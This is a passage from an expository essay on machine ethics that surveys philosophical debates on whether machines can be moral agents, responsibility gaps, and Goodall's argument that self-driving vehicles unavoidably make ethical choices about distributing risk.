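Johnson thinks computers can meet all of these conditions except the one about mental states. A program that switches off a life-support machine sends a signal because of its internal state, and the signal harms a patient. But the program has no beliefs or desires, and even if people called its states mental, none would be a freely formed intention. She imagines two men, John and Jack, with identical beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary. John shoots her and Jack doesn't, because only John formed the intention to, and Johnson attributes that difference to their freedom. She argues that moral responsibility makes no sense without freedom, and concludes that computers are not and never can be moral agents.

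One reply is that neural networks learn to behave in ways their programmers can't predict, which might be a kind of freedom. Johnson answers that nobody can know whether it is the kind that matters in human beings. This answer is too weak to support her conclusion. If human freedom is somewhat mysterious, as she admits, she can show at most that nobody has grounds for saying machines have it.

Another reply comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought it reasonable to say that a chess computer wants to win, as long as this is the best way to predict its moves. On this view, some machines already have desires. Johnson regards such talk as metaphor, and thinks that stretching the word "mental" to cover computers makes moral agency harder to understand. Even if Dennett is right about desires, a machine would still lack the freedom that Johnson also requires.

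Johnson still places computers within morality. People design them to respond in certain ways to certain inputs and could have designed them differently, whereas natural objects are as they are by necessity. Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designers nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, but the designers made a device that explodes under anyone's weight, and the soldiers chose where to lay it. Johnson therefore calls computers moral entities, but not moral agents, and wants moral evaluation to cover the designer, the machine and the user together.

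### Agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, had already proposed that a moral agent need not have a mind. In their "mind-less morality", an agent needs only three abilities: interactivity (changing its state in response to a stimulus), autonomy (changing its state without one) and adaptability (changing the rules by which its state changes). Whether something has these abilities depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. They define morality as a threshold on those features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it.

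Suppose the feature is the gap a car leaves when it overtakes cyclists, and the threshold is 1.5 metres. A car that always leaves 1.6 metres counts as good, and a car that once leaves 1.4 metres counts as evil. An observer can check this easily, without knowing how the car made its decisions. But the test is crude, because a car that came too close once while avoiding a falling branch would also count as evil. An observer could add more features to deal with the branch, but somebody still has to choose the features and the threshold, and most of the moral thinking goes into that choice.

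The level of abstraction also determines whether the car is an agent at all. If its software stays fixed between updates, an engineer who can see the code will say the car cannot change its own rules, but a neighbour who watches it improve over several months may think it can. Johnson objects that levels of abstraction that separate the machine from the people who design and use it are irrelevant to moral agency. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, agree with her about designers. They hold that a machine working from rules it cannot modify is not a moral agent, and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. Even if a machine could rewrite all its rules, they think its designer would still have strong moral responsibility.

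Much of this dispute is about the word "agent". Floridi and Sanders separate morality from responsibility, so they can call a machine evil without claiming that it deserves blame. They also count animals and organisations as moral agents. Their critics worry that most people do not make this separation. Johnson and Miller (2008) responded to Floridi and Sanders in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, insisting that responsibility must stay tied to human beings.

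Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, offers a more convenient term. He suggests that artefacts can be moral factors, which influence moral outcomes without being agents. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that the order in which a search engine lists its results influences what people get to see. Anyone can criticise that order without thinking of the search engine as an agent, so Brey's term seems to keep the useful part of Floridi and Sanders's proposal without the misleading part.

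### Acting for the right reasons

A politician who gives money to the poor only to be photographed does something good for a bad reason. Some philosophers think a machine falls even further short of acting morally, because it has no reasons for what it does.

Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms are not moral agents because they feel nothing. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises her argument, a being that feels nothing cannot value anything, and without valuing anything it cannot act for moral reasons. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because other pains give her some idea of what it is like, but an algorithm has felt no pain from which to form such an idea.

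The argument depends on the view, which Véliz takes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, that sentiment is what moves people to act morally. Followers of Kant, who thought that reason alone can move a person, will reject this view, but they usually require free will instead, which leads back to Johnson's objection. Véliz's argument also assumes that machines feel nothing. Nobody can prove this, just as nobody can prove that rocks feel nothing, but there is little evidence that present machines feel.

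Formosa and Ryan suggested that software might contain a functional equivalent of guilt. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, doubt that guilt could play its role in moral reasoning if the agent never experienced it. Whether they are right depends on what that role is. A program could become more cautious after causing harm, as a guilty person might, but it would not feel sorry.

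In *Why machines cannot be moral*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2021) argues that anyone who tries to build ethics into a machine has misunderstood what ethics is. He draws on his fellow Australian Raimond Gaita, who, according to a summary by BioEdge (2025), emphasises human emotions, people's ability to express themselves, and the life history that gives a person ethical authority. One of Sparrow's premises, set out in Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability*, is that people can often take an expert's word on a theoretical question but should rely on someone's moral advice only under further conditions. A customer can trust a pharmacist she has never met to tell her how many tablets to take. If she is wondering whether to move her father into a care home, she may want to hear from someone who has faced such a decision. A machine has no such experience, so on Sparrow's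 view it cannot have ethical authority.

*On AI moral advisors for sustainability* argues against Sparrow, and philosophers who think the truth of a moral claim doesn't depend on who makes it also have an obvious reason to disagree with him. But even if he is right about advice, much of moral life doesn't involve giving any. A cyclist wants the car behind her to keep its distance, which it can do without advising her on how to live.

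Sison and Redín base their own objection on Aristotle, who held that a voluntary act originates in the agent and that the agent knows what he is doing. They argue that moral agents are beings that perform voluntary acts. In their view, a machine meets neither of Aristotle's conditions, because other people supply its goal and instructions, and it follows them without understanding what they are for. It can choose the means to a goal but not the goal itself. They conclude that a machine cannot act voluntarily and so cannot be a moral agent.

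Sison and Redín also distinguish making from acting. People judge making by the product, so a good shipbuilder is one who builds good ships. They judge acting partly by the agent's character, and in particular by practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for as part of a good life. Sison and Redín treat what machines do as making. A chess program that wins is a good chess program, but that doesn't make it morally good. In their view, machines are useful or useless, and moral praise and blame belong to the people behind them.

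If getting goals from outside were enough to rule out moral action, it would rule out human beings too, because many of their desires come from their genes and upbringing. Sison and Redín argue more convincingly that people can reflect on their goals and judge whether those goals are good. No current driving program can do this. A car told to go to the airport cannot judge whether the trip is a good idea. It is harder to say whether every possible machine would lack this ability.

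They also claim that an agent who cannot behave badly is probably not free, and so is not acting voluntarily. The Andersons would regard this limitation as an advantage. In the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, they say they don't want machines to be able to act unethically, and their co-author Rosas agrees that no machine should be free to set morality aside for selfish reasons. The Andersons also say that a machine can make ethical decisions and act on them without having the qualities that make humans responsible, and they want the designers and builders to be blamed for any unethical behaviour. The Andersons and the Aristotelians therefore disagree about whether a machine can behave ethically, but both would blame its designers and builders when it doesn't.

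### Robots as tools

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson holds that robots are tools people own, and that nobody should design them to be moral agents. In her view, people decide what robots are like, so they can avoid creating robots they would owe anything to. Formosa and Ryan report two of her reasons: it would be wrong to make something that could suffer, and people may blame a robot when they should blame its developers or owner. Formosa and Ryan also cite evidence that people tend to treat robots as morally responsible even when the robots clearly are not, which gives the second worry some support.

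Amanda Sharkey, who also works on robot ethics, agrees that machines lack what moral agency requires. Formosa and Ryan list her among those who regard robots as instruments and assign all responsibility to the people who develop or own them. They also say she suggests that pretending a robot is responsible might sometimes be useful, because it could help to improve the robot. That seems harmless if everyone remembers it is a pretence, but Bryson worries that people will forget.

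A related objection is that people want robots as servants, and that keeping them in servitude might be wrong if they became moral agents. The word "robot" comes from the Czech for servitude. Formosa and Ryan answer that this objection applies mainly to conscious machines. A car that counts pedestrians and swerves towards the smaller group would have no important moral status, even if it were a very simple moral agent. Mistreating a humanoid robot with advanced social skills might still be wrong, because it could encourage people to mistreat each other.

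They also argue that although enslaving conscious robots would be wrong, that is no reason not to build them, just as the wrongness of enslaving children is no reason not to have children. Sison and Redín find the comparison astonishing. It is weak because people don't usually have children to put them to work, whereas a company probably would build conscious robots for that purpose.

The tool view is right for any car that exists today. When a carpenter injures someone with a hammer, it is fairly clear that he is to blame because he was holding it, but the tool view does not settle who is responsible for a tool that works by itself.

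### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no person seems fully answerable for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, and Johnson sets out Matthias's argument and several replies in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014). Matthias thought it unjust to hold people responsible for what they cannot control. Some machines change their own rules while they operate, so their makers can no longer control or predict what they do. He concluded that nobody has enough control over a growing number of machine actions to take responsibility for them. In 2007 Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. He argued that neither the programmers, the commanding officer nor the weapon itself could fairly take the blame, and concluded that it is unethical to use such weapons.

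Some critics reject the premise that people are responsible only for what they can control. Under strict liability, for example, people are legally responsible for certain harms even if they could not have prevented them. Other critics argue that engineers who build a dangerous machine have a professional duty that makes them responsible for it, even if they cannot control it. The philosopher Peter Asaro has examined how existing laws, including those on defective products and on people who act on another's behalf, might cover machines that learn.

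Thomas Hellström suggests that robots themselves might become responsible once they can learn from praise and blame. Johnson replies that Hellström's argument rests on people's inclination to treat robots as responsible, which does not show that they are.

Johnson herself thinks that those who predict a gap misunderstand both responsibility and how technology develops. They assume that the nature of a machine settles who is responsible for it. But people decide what to build and whether to use it, and they can also develop practices for assigning responsibility. In her 2006 paper she imagined a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in each and gets better at it with time. Eventually neither the designer nor the user knows exactly how it works. Johnson says they are still responsible, because they took a risk in creating and launching something they might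 not fully understand.

Sison and Redín similarly argue that a machine can do nothing outside its algorithm, however unpredictable it is. This is true but doesn't help much, because a learning algorithm can produce behaviour that nobody intended or foresaw. Johnson's point about risk is better, though her example of planting worms in other people's computers is an easy one because nobody should be doing that. Suppose a car company tests its vehicle carefully and releases it because it crashes less often than human drivers do, and one of the cars then kills a pedestrian in a way that no one could reasonably have predicted. The company took a risk, but arguably a justified one. In that case there may be nobody to blame, because nobody did anything wrong. Someone should still compensate the family, explain what happened and try to prevent it from happening again, and strict liability can at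 least ensure the compensation.

Formosa and Ryan think that regulation or convention can fill a gap of this kind. The law could make the manufacturers or owners take full legal responsibility for their vehicles. Alternatively, Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin have proposed a compulsory tax or insurance policy for everyone who uses a self-driving vehicle, to cover the risks that these vehicles impose on others. To take invented figures, if a million vehicles cause 40 serious crashes a year at an average cost of $500,000, each user pays

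40 × $500,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = $20 a year.

Users pay the same whether or not their cars hit anyone. That seems fair, because they all exposed other people to much the same risk, and the unlucky ones did not drive any worse.

Sison and Redín object that such schemes invite freeloading and moral hazard, which is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. Passengers have little control over the software, so the hazard lies mostly with the manufacturer, which might spend less on safety if its customers paid for its mistakes. A scheme that charged more for models with worse safety records, or charged the manufacturers directly, would reduce the problem.

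Insurance also leaves what the philosopher John Danaher called a retribution gap. After a death, people often want a particular person punished, and a payment from a common fund will not satisfy them. Formosa and Ryan respond with Sven Nyholm's idea of responsibility networks, in which several people share responsibility for what a machine does. Nyholm compares this with owning a dog. The owner does not fully control the dog but can still be legally and even morally responsible for what it does.

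The comparison suits manufacturers better than private owners. A dog's owner can train it, but someone who buys a self-driving car usually cannot retrain the software. The wish for retribution does not show that anybody deserves punishment. If an engineer hid a fault or a manager skipped a test, people can blame that person in the ordinary way. If nobody did anything wrong, it would be unjust to punish someone to satisfy the public. Cases in which dozens of people each made a small mistake are harder. Formosa and Ryan claim that these are practical problems that need not stop anyone from building such machines, but they do not claim to have solved them.

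More recently, philosophers have extended the argument to what machines tell people. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, report a near consensus that machines are not moral agents and cannot be responsible for what their outputs cause. They argue that if this leaves a responsibility gap, it also leaves a testimony gap. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that anyone who makes a claim takes responsibility for it. On this view, a machine cannot take that responsibility, so its output does not give people a reason to believe something in the way another person's word does.

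This matters for language models because they answer people's questions in sentences. If Sparrow and his co-authors are right, when a chatbot tells a man that two medicines are safe together, nobody has vouched for that claim. The answer may still be evidence. A thermometer can't take responsibility for its readings, but people reasonably believe one that has proved accurate. They could treat a chatbot the same way if they knew how often it was right about medicines, though its fluent answers may tempt them to trust it without finding out.

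### Do these objections apply to a self-driving car?

Suppose the critics are right that a car is only a tool, with no intentions, feelings or practical wisdom. If it overtakes a cyclist with half a metre to spare and saves its passenger four seconds, people can still ask whether the time saved justifies the danger to the cyclist. They already ask such questions about traffic lights. Elderly pedestrians have a legitimate complaint if the green phase is too short for them to cross, whether or not the light is a moral agent. Johnson's account even supports the complaint, because someone designed the light and could have designed it differently.

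The objections do affect how people should describe the car. It never forms an intention, so under Johnson's conditions it makes no ethical choices, although Goodall's defenders often say that it makes them. It would be more accurate to say that the car carries out its designers' choices, or that it behaves as it does because they failed to consider something. Formosa and Ryan would still call some cars simple moral agents, but they too would let the law place full responsibility on the manufacturer.

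Whether a machine's lack of moral reasons matters depends on the task. A dying patient may want company from someone who cares about her, and a robot that says kind things cannot give her that. On the road, people mainly need others to slow down, keep their distance and stop in time. If a car passes a cyclist at a safe distance, she has no complaint just because it felt no concern for her. A crash in which the software has to select a victim may be different, since some people believe that only a human should ever make that choice. Sison and Redín point out that nobody is obliged to put machines in that position, and that the law could always require a human in the loop. But a human who has only a second or two to intervene may be unable to help.

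They also give an example of responsibility involving a self-driving car. A man ignores the instructions for his car and sits in the back seat on a busy highway, and the car crashes. He didn't want a crash, but he voluntarily did something that made one likely, so they hold him responsible. This is convincing for a level 2 vehicle, which requires someone to watch the road. In a level 4 vehicle operating within its limits, the passenger has nothing to do and may sit anywhere. If responsibility goes to whoever voluntarily created the danger, it then falls mainly on the company that decided the car did not need a driver.

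## Would moral programming work, and could the research do harm?

A critic can accept that a machine able to reason about right and wrong would be useful but still expect any attempt to build one to fail. Programmers may have no suitable ethics to give the machine, or it may be unable to apply the ethics they give it. Some critics also think the research could do harm even if it succeeded.

### Disagreement about ethics

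No ethical theory is universally accepted, so a programmer who picks one will be programming something that many reasonable people reject. Utilitarians and followers of Kant, for instance, often give different answers to trolley cases. Formosa and Ryan reply that people still agree about a lot. Every plausible theory, for example, condemns killing people for fun. Engineers have come closest to building artificial moral agents for war and health care, where the laws of war and biomedical ethics already provide broadly accepted principles. Academic debate also exaggerates the disagreement, because philosophers test their theories on hard cases.

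Agreeing on principles doesn't settle what a robot should do, because people can weigh the same principles differently. Suppose a care robot has to decide whether to keep pressing a patient to take a pill she has refused. Its designers score the harm of a missed dose at 2 and respect for her refusal at 3. If both count equally, the robot accepts her refusal, but if harm counts double, the score is 4 against 3 and the robot tries again. Two doctors could therefore agree on both duties and both scores and still disagree about what the robot should do.

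Formosa and Ryan also point out that people face hard moral decisions all the time and don't stop making them because others disagree. A self-driving vehicle that is about to crash has to do something, and there is no time to ask a human. Formosa and Ryan don't see this as a reason to abandon such vehicles, which might save thousands of lives a year.

Formosa and Ryan are right that disagreement is no excuse for doing nothing. But a company decides for everyone who uses its product. A nurse who is too insistent affects only her own patients, who can ask for another nurse, while a manufacturer that makes the same choice applies it in thousands of homes at once. Disagreement therefore raises the question of who has the authority to decide. Formosa and Ryan mention users, manufacturers and regulators as candidates, and treat the choice among them as a problem about how to build the machines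 rather than a reason not to build them. Democracies face the same problem with speed limits and assisted dying, and settle it through procedures that people can accept even when they lose the vote. A regulator could do something similar for robots.

In his joint reply with colleagues, Adam Poulsen proposes that, in the absence of absolute moral truths, machines should make ethical decisions only in a limited range of situations that people have chosen beforehand. This reduces the number of disputed cases a machine has to handle, but someone still has to decide which situations to include.

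Even a principle that everyone accepts has to be turned into something a computer can use. Fisher, List and colleagues report in *Engineering Moral Machines* that participants in a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, saw this as the immediate challenge for philosophers. One such principle might be that a robot should respect a patient's choices. If she refuses her pill at breakfast, agrees at lunch and seems confused by evening, the program needs a way to tell which answer was her choice.

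Formosa and Ryan think programmers may not have to spell everything out, since programs have learned to play Go like experts even though nobody can write down exactly how to do it. The comparison is encouraging about learning in general, but a Go program can be trained on whether it won each game. A care robot has no such signal and can learn only from people's judgments of what it did, and those people may disagree.

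### Moral theories that forbid the machine

Machine ethicists often ask whether they could program a given moral theory into a machine. In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens asked whether the theory would permit them to do so, and he concluded that Kant's theory would not.

Kant thought that a moral agent is rational and free, which means that it can work out by reason what it ought to do and then do it. His highest principle, the categorical imperative, tells such an agent to act only on principles that it could will everyone to follow. It also forbids treating rational beings merely as means to someone else's ends. White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, presents Tonkens's argument as a dilemma, in which machine ethicists fail whether or not they manage to build a Kantian agent. The steps are roughly these:

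1. A Kantian moral agent is free, and a free agent is able to act wrongly.
2. Machine ethicists want a robot that always acts ethically because its rules determine everything it does. Such a robot is not free, so it is not a Kantian moral agent.
3. If they built a free and rational machine instead, it would have dignity, and the categorical imperative would protect it as it protects people.
4. They would have made this machine to serve human purposes, and so would have treated it merely as a means, which the categorical imperative forbids.

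Tonkens adds that people would owe a free machine rights and a status much like their own, and he assumes that machine ethicists don't want to grant them. He illustrates the lack of freedom in the second step with a military robot that could not hold its fire after a sound order to shoot. *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* reaches a similar conclusion about the first two steps. It argues that an agent can experience morality as something it ought to do only if it could do otherwise, so engineers would have to make a genuine moral robot capable of immoral behaviour. The paper argues that nobody could morally want that, and that people should want only robots that simulate moral behaviour.

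White accepts that a Kantian agent must be able to do wrong but rejects the fourth step. He compares engineers to parents, who are responsible for what they bring into the world, and argues that they may create free machines as long as they give the right kinds of machine the rights they deserve. Kant's wording supports White, because it forbids treating people merely as means. Parents who hope their daughter will take over the farm do not treat her this way if she can refuse, and the makers of a free machine could give it the same choice. Tonkens is probably right about what would happen in practice, since few companies would pay for a robot that might refuse to work, but this does not follow from Kant's theory. White also argues that the categorical imperative requires people to create such machines. This is much harder to accept, because a duty to respect rational beings doesn't obviously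 include a duty to make more of them.

The argument affects only people who want to build a full Kantian agent. A reminder robot that never lies to its patient follows a rule that Kant would approve of. The robot has no free will, so on Kant's view nobody wrongs it by using it. Tonkens would deny that it is a genuine ethical robot, but it would still tell the patient the truth. *Kantian deontology for AI* (Sanwoolu, 2025) similarly argues that developers can align AI with Kant's ethics even though the AI is not a moral agent.

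According to Formosa and Ryan, Tonkens also argued against artificial moral agents from virtue ethics, in a way that resembles the Kantian argument, and from utilitarianism. The utilitarian argument is that the billions of dollars needed to develop them might do more good in health care or education. Formosa and Ryan answer that society can pay for both, and that nobody normally asks a field of research to prove that it is the best use of money. The second answer is an odd one to give a utilitarian, who applies that test to all spending. But the same test would also rule out funding for most opera houses and much of philosophy, so the objection is not specific to machine ethics.

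Nobody yet has the facts needed to tell whether the research would pass. To take invented figures, if $1 billion of research prevented 10,000 deaths, each life saved would cost $100,000. A vaccination programme that saved a life for $5,000 would save twenty times as many lives with the same money.

### Limits of knowledge and computation

In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014), AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that moral programming might make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations but could never guarantee it. He attributed this to the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of real machines and the complexity of the world.

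On this view, ethics is difficult because duties conflict, and sometimes no option satisfies them all. Suppose a patient with dementia asks her care robot where her husband is. He died years ago, and the news will upset her as much as it did the first time. If the robot has duties both to be honest and to spare her distress, it will fail in one of them whatever it says, and better programming won't change that.

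The limits of computation are easiest to see in a utilitarian machine, which is supposed to compare the consequences of everything it could do. Suppose it has 10 possible actions at every step and plans n steps ahead. The number of possible plans is

10 × 10 × … × 10 = 10ⁿ.

If a machine can choose among ten actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible plans of 20 steps. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 3,000 years, to check them all. The machine would also have to predict what each plan would do to everyone affected, using incomplete information about what they want and how they will react.

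No designer would try to check every plan, and people don't either. The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare thought people should mostly follow simple rules, such as keeping promises, and work out the consequences only when the rules give no answer. A machine could do the same, or it could calculate for as long as it has time and then fall back on its rules. These methods make the problem manageable, but they don't restore the guarantee, because a rule that usually leads to good results will sometimes lead to a bad one.

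It is less clear why anyone should demand a guarantee that a machine will always behave ethically. Hospitals employ nurses who occasionally make bad moral decisions, and the alternative to an imperfect machine is often an imperfect or exhausted person. Brundage's argument applies to designers who promise such a guarantee, but not to those who claim only that their machine will behave better than what it replaces, if they can show it.

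One disadvantage of software is that every copy makes the same mistakes. If one nurse has poor judgement about when to call a doctor, her colleagues may notice and correct her. If 100,000 robots run the same program, each makes 10 such decisions a day and the program goes wrong once in 10,000 decisions, there will be 100 mistakes every day, and they will tend to affect the same kind of patient. But once engineers find the fault, they can correct it in all the robots at once, which is not possible with nurses.

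Brundage also argued that machine ethics would not ensure good social outcomes even if researchers solved all its technical problems. Suppose a navigation app accurately gives every driver the quickest legal route. If thousands of drivers use it, it may send them all down a quiet street past a school. Each recommendation is reasonable, but together they cause harm because so many drivers follow them. Residents would still need a council that can restrict traffic on their street, even if each driver's app were designed to make more ethical choices.

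### Winfield's rescue experiments

Alan Winfield's experiments with a guard robot show some of these limits in a very simple setting. The robot followed Asimov's rule about preventing harm but could not keep every figure from falling into a hole. Keith Miller, Marty Wolf and Frances Grodzinsky thought the robot needed more capability rather than more ethics.

A made-up example shows how far they are right. Two figures are walking towards the hole from opposite sides, and each will reach the edge in 4 seconds. The robot needs 3 seconds to get to either of them and another 3 to get from one to the other. It stops the first in time but would reach the second after 6 seconds, which is 2 seconds too late. If engineers doubled its speed, it would reach the first after 1.5 seconds and the second after 3, and save both. In this case more speed solves the problem, and ethics isn't needed.

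If the figures start only 2 seconds from the edge, even the faster robot will lose one of them. Formosa and Ryan had such cases in mind when they replied that a robot must sometimes make a moral choice.

But when the two figures are alike and equally close, there may be no moral reason to choose one over the other, because the rule about preventing harm doesn't favour either. A robot that kept recalculating might turn back and forth until both had fallen. It needs to pick one and stick to its decision, which requires neither more speed nor more ethical reasoning. A real moral choice arises only if the figures differ in a way that might matter, for example if one is a child or if there are three people on one side and one on the other. Greater capability makes such choices rarer, but people will still disagree about those that remain.

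### Could the research do harm?

A laboratory robot that guards a hole endangers no one. Winfield's discovery that a tiny change to the code could make an ethical robot aggressive did no damage and gave engineers a useful warning. Most of the risks critics describe would come from using such machines widely, though research makes that use more likely.

Deliberate misuse is one possible harm. Reiter and colleagues report an argument by the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues that a person who leaves a moral decision to a machine may feel more distant from its victims, even if the machine decides exactly as the person would have. A landlord who would hesitate to evict a family himself might find it easier to approve an eviction list drawn up by his software. People with bad intentions could exploit this distance or deliberately teach a machine to behave unethically. Officials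 have long used committees and forms to distance themselves from their decisions in a similar way. Requiring a named person to answer for every eviction would help in both cases, although it would not make the landlord feel any closer to the family.

Machines could also spread one set of values at the expense of others. In some places doctors tell a dying patient the truth directly, while in others they speak to the family first. A company that sells the same care robot everywhere will follow one custom, and patients who grew up with the other may have little say. Reiter and colleagues found that current designs offer hardly any way to account for culture or a society's preferences, and that almost all of them assume users cannot influence the result. More adjustable designs would help, but few people would want an employer to be able to switch off the rules that make a robot protect workers.

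Some dangers are specific to the people in a machine's care. Formosa and Ryan mention research suggesting that children readily assume robots have emotions, and that an unhealthy attachment to one might make it harder for them to bond with people. Robots that look after lonely old people could give relatives and governments an excuse to neglect them. Making the robot more ethical would not remove the excuse and might strengthen it, since a family can more easily stay away if the machine seems kind. Formosa and Ryan take these dangers as reasons for caution in particular settings, and they are right that none of them counts against every artificial moral agent.

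The most far-reaching worry is moral deskilling, the loss of moral skill through lack of practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that new technology could cause it. Weavers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century rightly expected the machines to make them lose their skills, but a society can more easily do without hand weavers than without people who can tell when they are hurting someone. Formosa and Ryan answer that a single machine in a laboratory deskills nobody, and that the danger arises only if people hand over much of their moral work. They add that it would be perverse to refuse to create better moral decision-makers just so that people could keep making worse decisions themselves. People could keep up their moral skills through their relationships, by deciding how to live and vote, and through novels, videogames and virtual environments built for the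 purpose.

The point about perversity is convincing if the machines are better, but people need moral skill to judge whether they are. If a ward leaves every decision about refused medicine to a robot, after some years it will have nurses who have never made one. They will struggle to notice that the robot has become too insistent, or to take over when it fails. The same problem affects the Andersons' policy of leaving disputed questions to human beings. If machines handle all the easy cases, people will face the hard ones without the practice that the easy ones used to give them. Novels and games may help a little, but they are no substitute for practice on real cases. A hospital could instead have its nurses decide a share of the cases themselves and compare their decisions with the robot's, though this would take up some of the time that the robot was partly bought to save.

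### What language models change

Formosa and Ryan distinguished machines that can handle the moral problems of one domain, such as driving, from machines that could handle almost any moral problem. The second kind seemed to need common sense and an understanding of ordinary language, which some researchers suspected only a machine with roughly human intelligence could have. Such a machine might then become much more intelligent than people and threaten their survival, which would be a reason not to build it. Formosa and Ryan noted that this danger could also be a reason to work on machine ethics, since anyone who expects such machines will want ethical constraints ready before they are built.

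Language models can discuss a moral problem in ordinary language, whether it concerns a hospital or a quarrel between neighbours, without anyone first translating it into a formula. In the older terms they are a kind of hybrid, because a model learns patterns of moral judgement from an enormous amount of human writing and its developers can then add principles in plain English. This makes it easier for a machine to interpret a vague principle, such as respect for a patient's choices, in a situation its designers did not foresee.

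Training a language model on text doesn't settle moral disagreement, because the text contains that disagreement and developers still have to decide which answers to encourage. Fluency also doesn't make a model free in the sense that Tonkens's argument requires, so his dilemma doesn't apply to it. Sanwoolu, writing about transformer models (the type of neural network behind most language models), treats their lack of moral agency as no obstacle to Kantian alignment.

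Language models have also made it much easier to test a machine's moral judgement, because anyone can give one a thousand cases and mark the answers. But the score measures how far the model agrees with the people whose views are in the answer key, whether they are the majority or a group of philosophers. A high score shows that the model is ethical only if the key is right, and people disagree about which answers are right.

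A single score can also hide the cases that matter. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 cases are easy, such as whether to rob a blind man, and 100 are hard. A model that answers every easy case correctly and tosses a coin on the hard ones will score about

(900 + 50) ÷ 1,000 = 95 per cent.

A tester would do better to report the hard cases separately and to ask each question in several wordings, since a model whose verdict changes with the wording is probably not following a principle. Even then, the test covers only the model's written answers. A program that controls a wheelchair or a car also has to recognise the situation from its sensors and act in time, and a good written answer is weak evidence that it will.

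## Why would a vehicle with no ethics in its code still make ethical choices?

A motion planner determines how much danger each person faces, even if its code deals only with distances, speeds and penalties and contains nothing about fairness or duty. For this reason, Goodall argued in 2014 that engineers cannot leave ethics out of the vehicle, though they may believe they have. His argument, which can be called "the unavoidability argument", has become the standard answer to people who think self-driving vehicles need no ethics.

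### The argument step by step

Goodall did not number his steps, but they run roughly as follows:

1. Driving at a useful speed puts people at some risk, however good the vehicle is.
2. Each manoeuvre divides that risk among the people nearby in a particular way.
3. How to divide risk among people is an ethical question.
4. While the vehicle is driving itself, no human can answer that question in time.
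5. So the software answers it, or the people who wrote the software have already done so.

The first step is the claim that some risk remains because vehicles take time to stop. At 100 km/h, a passenger car needs three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor-trailer needs eight. To be completely safe, a vehicle would have to know what everyone around it would do during those seconds. Goodall thinks this is impossible even with perfect sensors and hardware that never fails. The claim would still hold for a vehicle that crashed far less often than a human driver.

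The second step applies to staying still as well as to moving. In *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, Goodall (2014) imagines an automated vehicle stopped at a crosswalk while a pedestrian crosses. A distracted driver is approaching from behind at 30 mph. If the automated vehicle pulls into the empty lane beside it, its passenger escapes, but the other car may hit the pedestrian. If it stays, it absorbs much of the impact, and its passenger has the protection of a modern car, which the pedestrian lacks. The software has to do one or the other, and neither option is ethically neutral.

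The third step needs a small correction, because some manoeuvres are better for everybody. Goodall seems right that any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics. But if a car can avoid a fallen branch by braking gently on an empty road, nobody has a complaint and the problem is purely technical. An ethical question arises when a path that protects one person puts another at risk or leaves somebody worse off in some other way.

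Such conflicts are common in traffic. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes a patent for a car that, when it is in the lane between a large truck and a small car on a freeway, moves closer to the small car, presumably because a crash with it would do less harm. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than the drivers of small cars, and none of these drivers would have agreed to that. A patent isn't evidence that any vehicle on the road behaves this way, but it shows that engineers had considered a manoeuvre that shifts danger from one stranger to another.

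The last step has two halves, and the second is the more accurate one. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), Goodall gives a simple formula for scoring a path when a crash is likely:

expected harm = Σ (severity of outcome × probability of outcome)

The sum covers every possible outcome of taking that path. Estimating the probabilities is among the hardest technical problems. Assigning the severities is the hardest part morally, because someone has to put death, injury and property damage on a single scale. The software does the arithmetic as the vehicle drives, using logic that a programmer settled months or years before.

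### Passing a cyclist

One of Goodall's examples is a vehicle that crosses the centreline to give a cyclist room. Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while another car approaches from the opposite direction. It can pass her in the centre of its lane, move out by half a metre or a metre to pass her, or wait behind her until the oncoming car has gone by. The figures below are invented, and give the expected deaths if cars took each option a billion times.

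| Manoeuvre | Cyclist | Occupants | Oncoming car | Total | Highest risk to any party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass from the lane centre | 60 | 2 | 2 | 64 | 60 |
| Pass half a metre out | 30 | 8 | 8 | 46 | 30 |
| Pass a metre out | 10 | 22 | 22 | 54 | 22 |
| Wait behind | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 4 |

For now, this comparison leaves out the option of waiting. An engineer who puts the occupants first will have the car pass from the lane centre. One who wants as few deaths as possible will move it out by half a metre. One who wants to minimise the greatest risk to any party will move it out by a metre. The three engineers agree about all the facts, so better sensors or more crash data would not settle their disagreement.

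Now suppose that a fourth engineer wants to avoid such questions and writes the rule "stay in the centre of the lane", which does not mention people. When her car passes the cyclist, it still divides the risk exactly as the occupants-first car does, with 60 deaths for the cyclist and 2 for each of the other parties. The cyclist is in the same danger from both cars, even though only one of the engineers meant to favour the occupants.

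The two rules sometimes lead to different actions. If a truck drifted over the centreline towards the car and the shoulder on the other side was empty, the occupants-first car would move onto the shoulder, while the lane-centre car would stay in the centre of its lane. So the fourth engineer has adopted a pattern of risks that nobody has examined, rather than the principle of putting occupants first, and that pattern happens to be the worst of the four for the cyclist.

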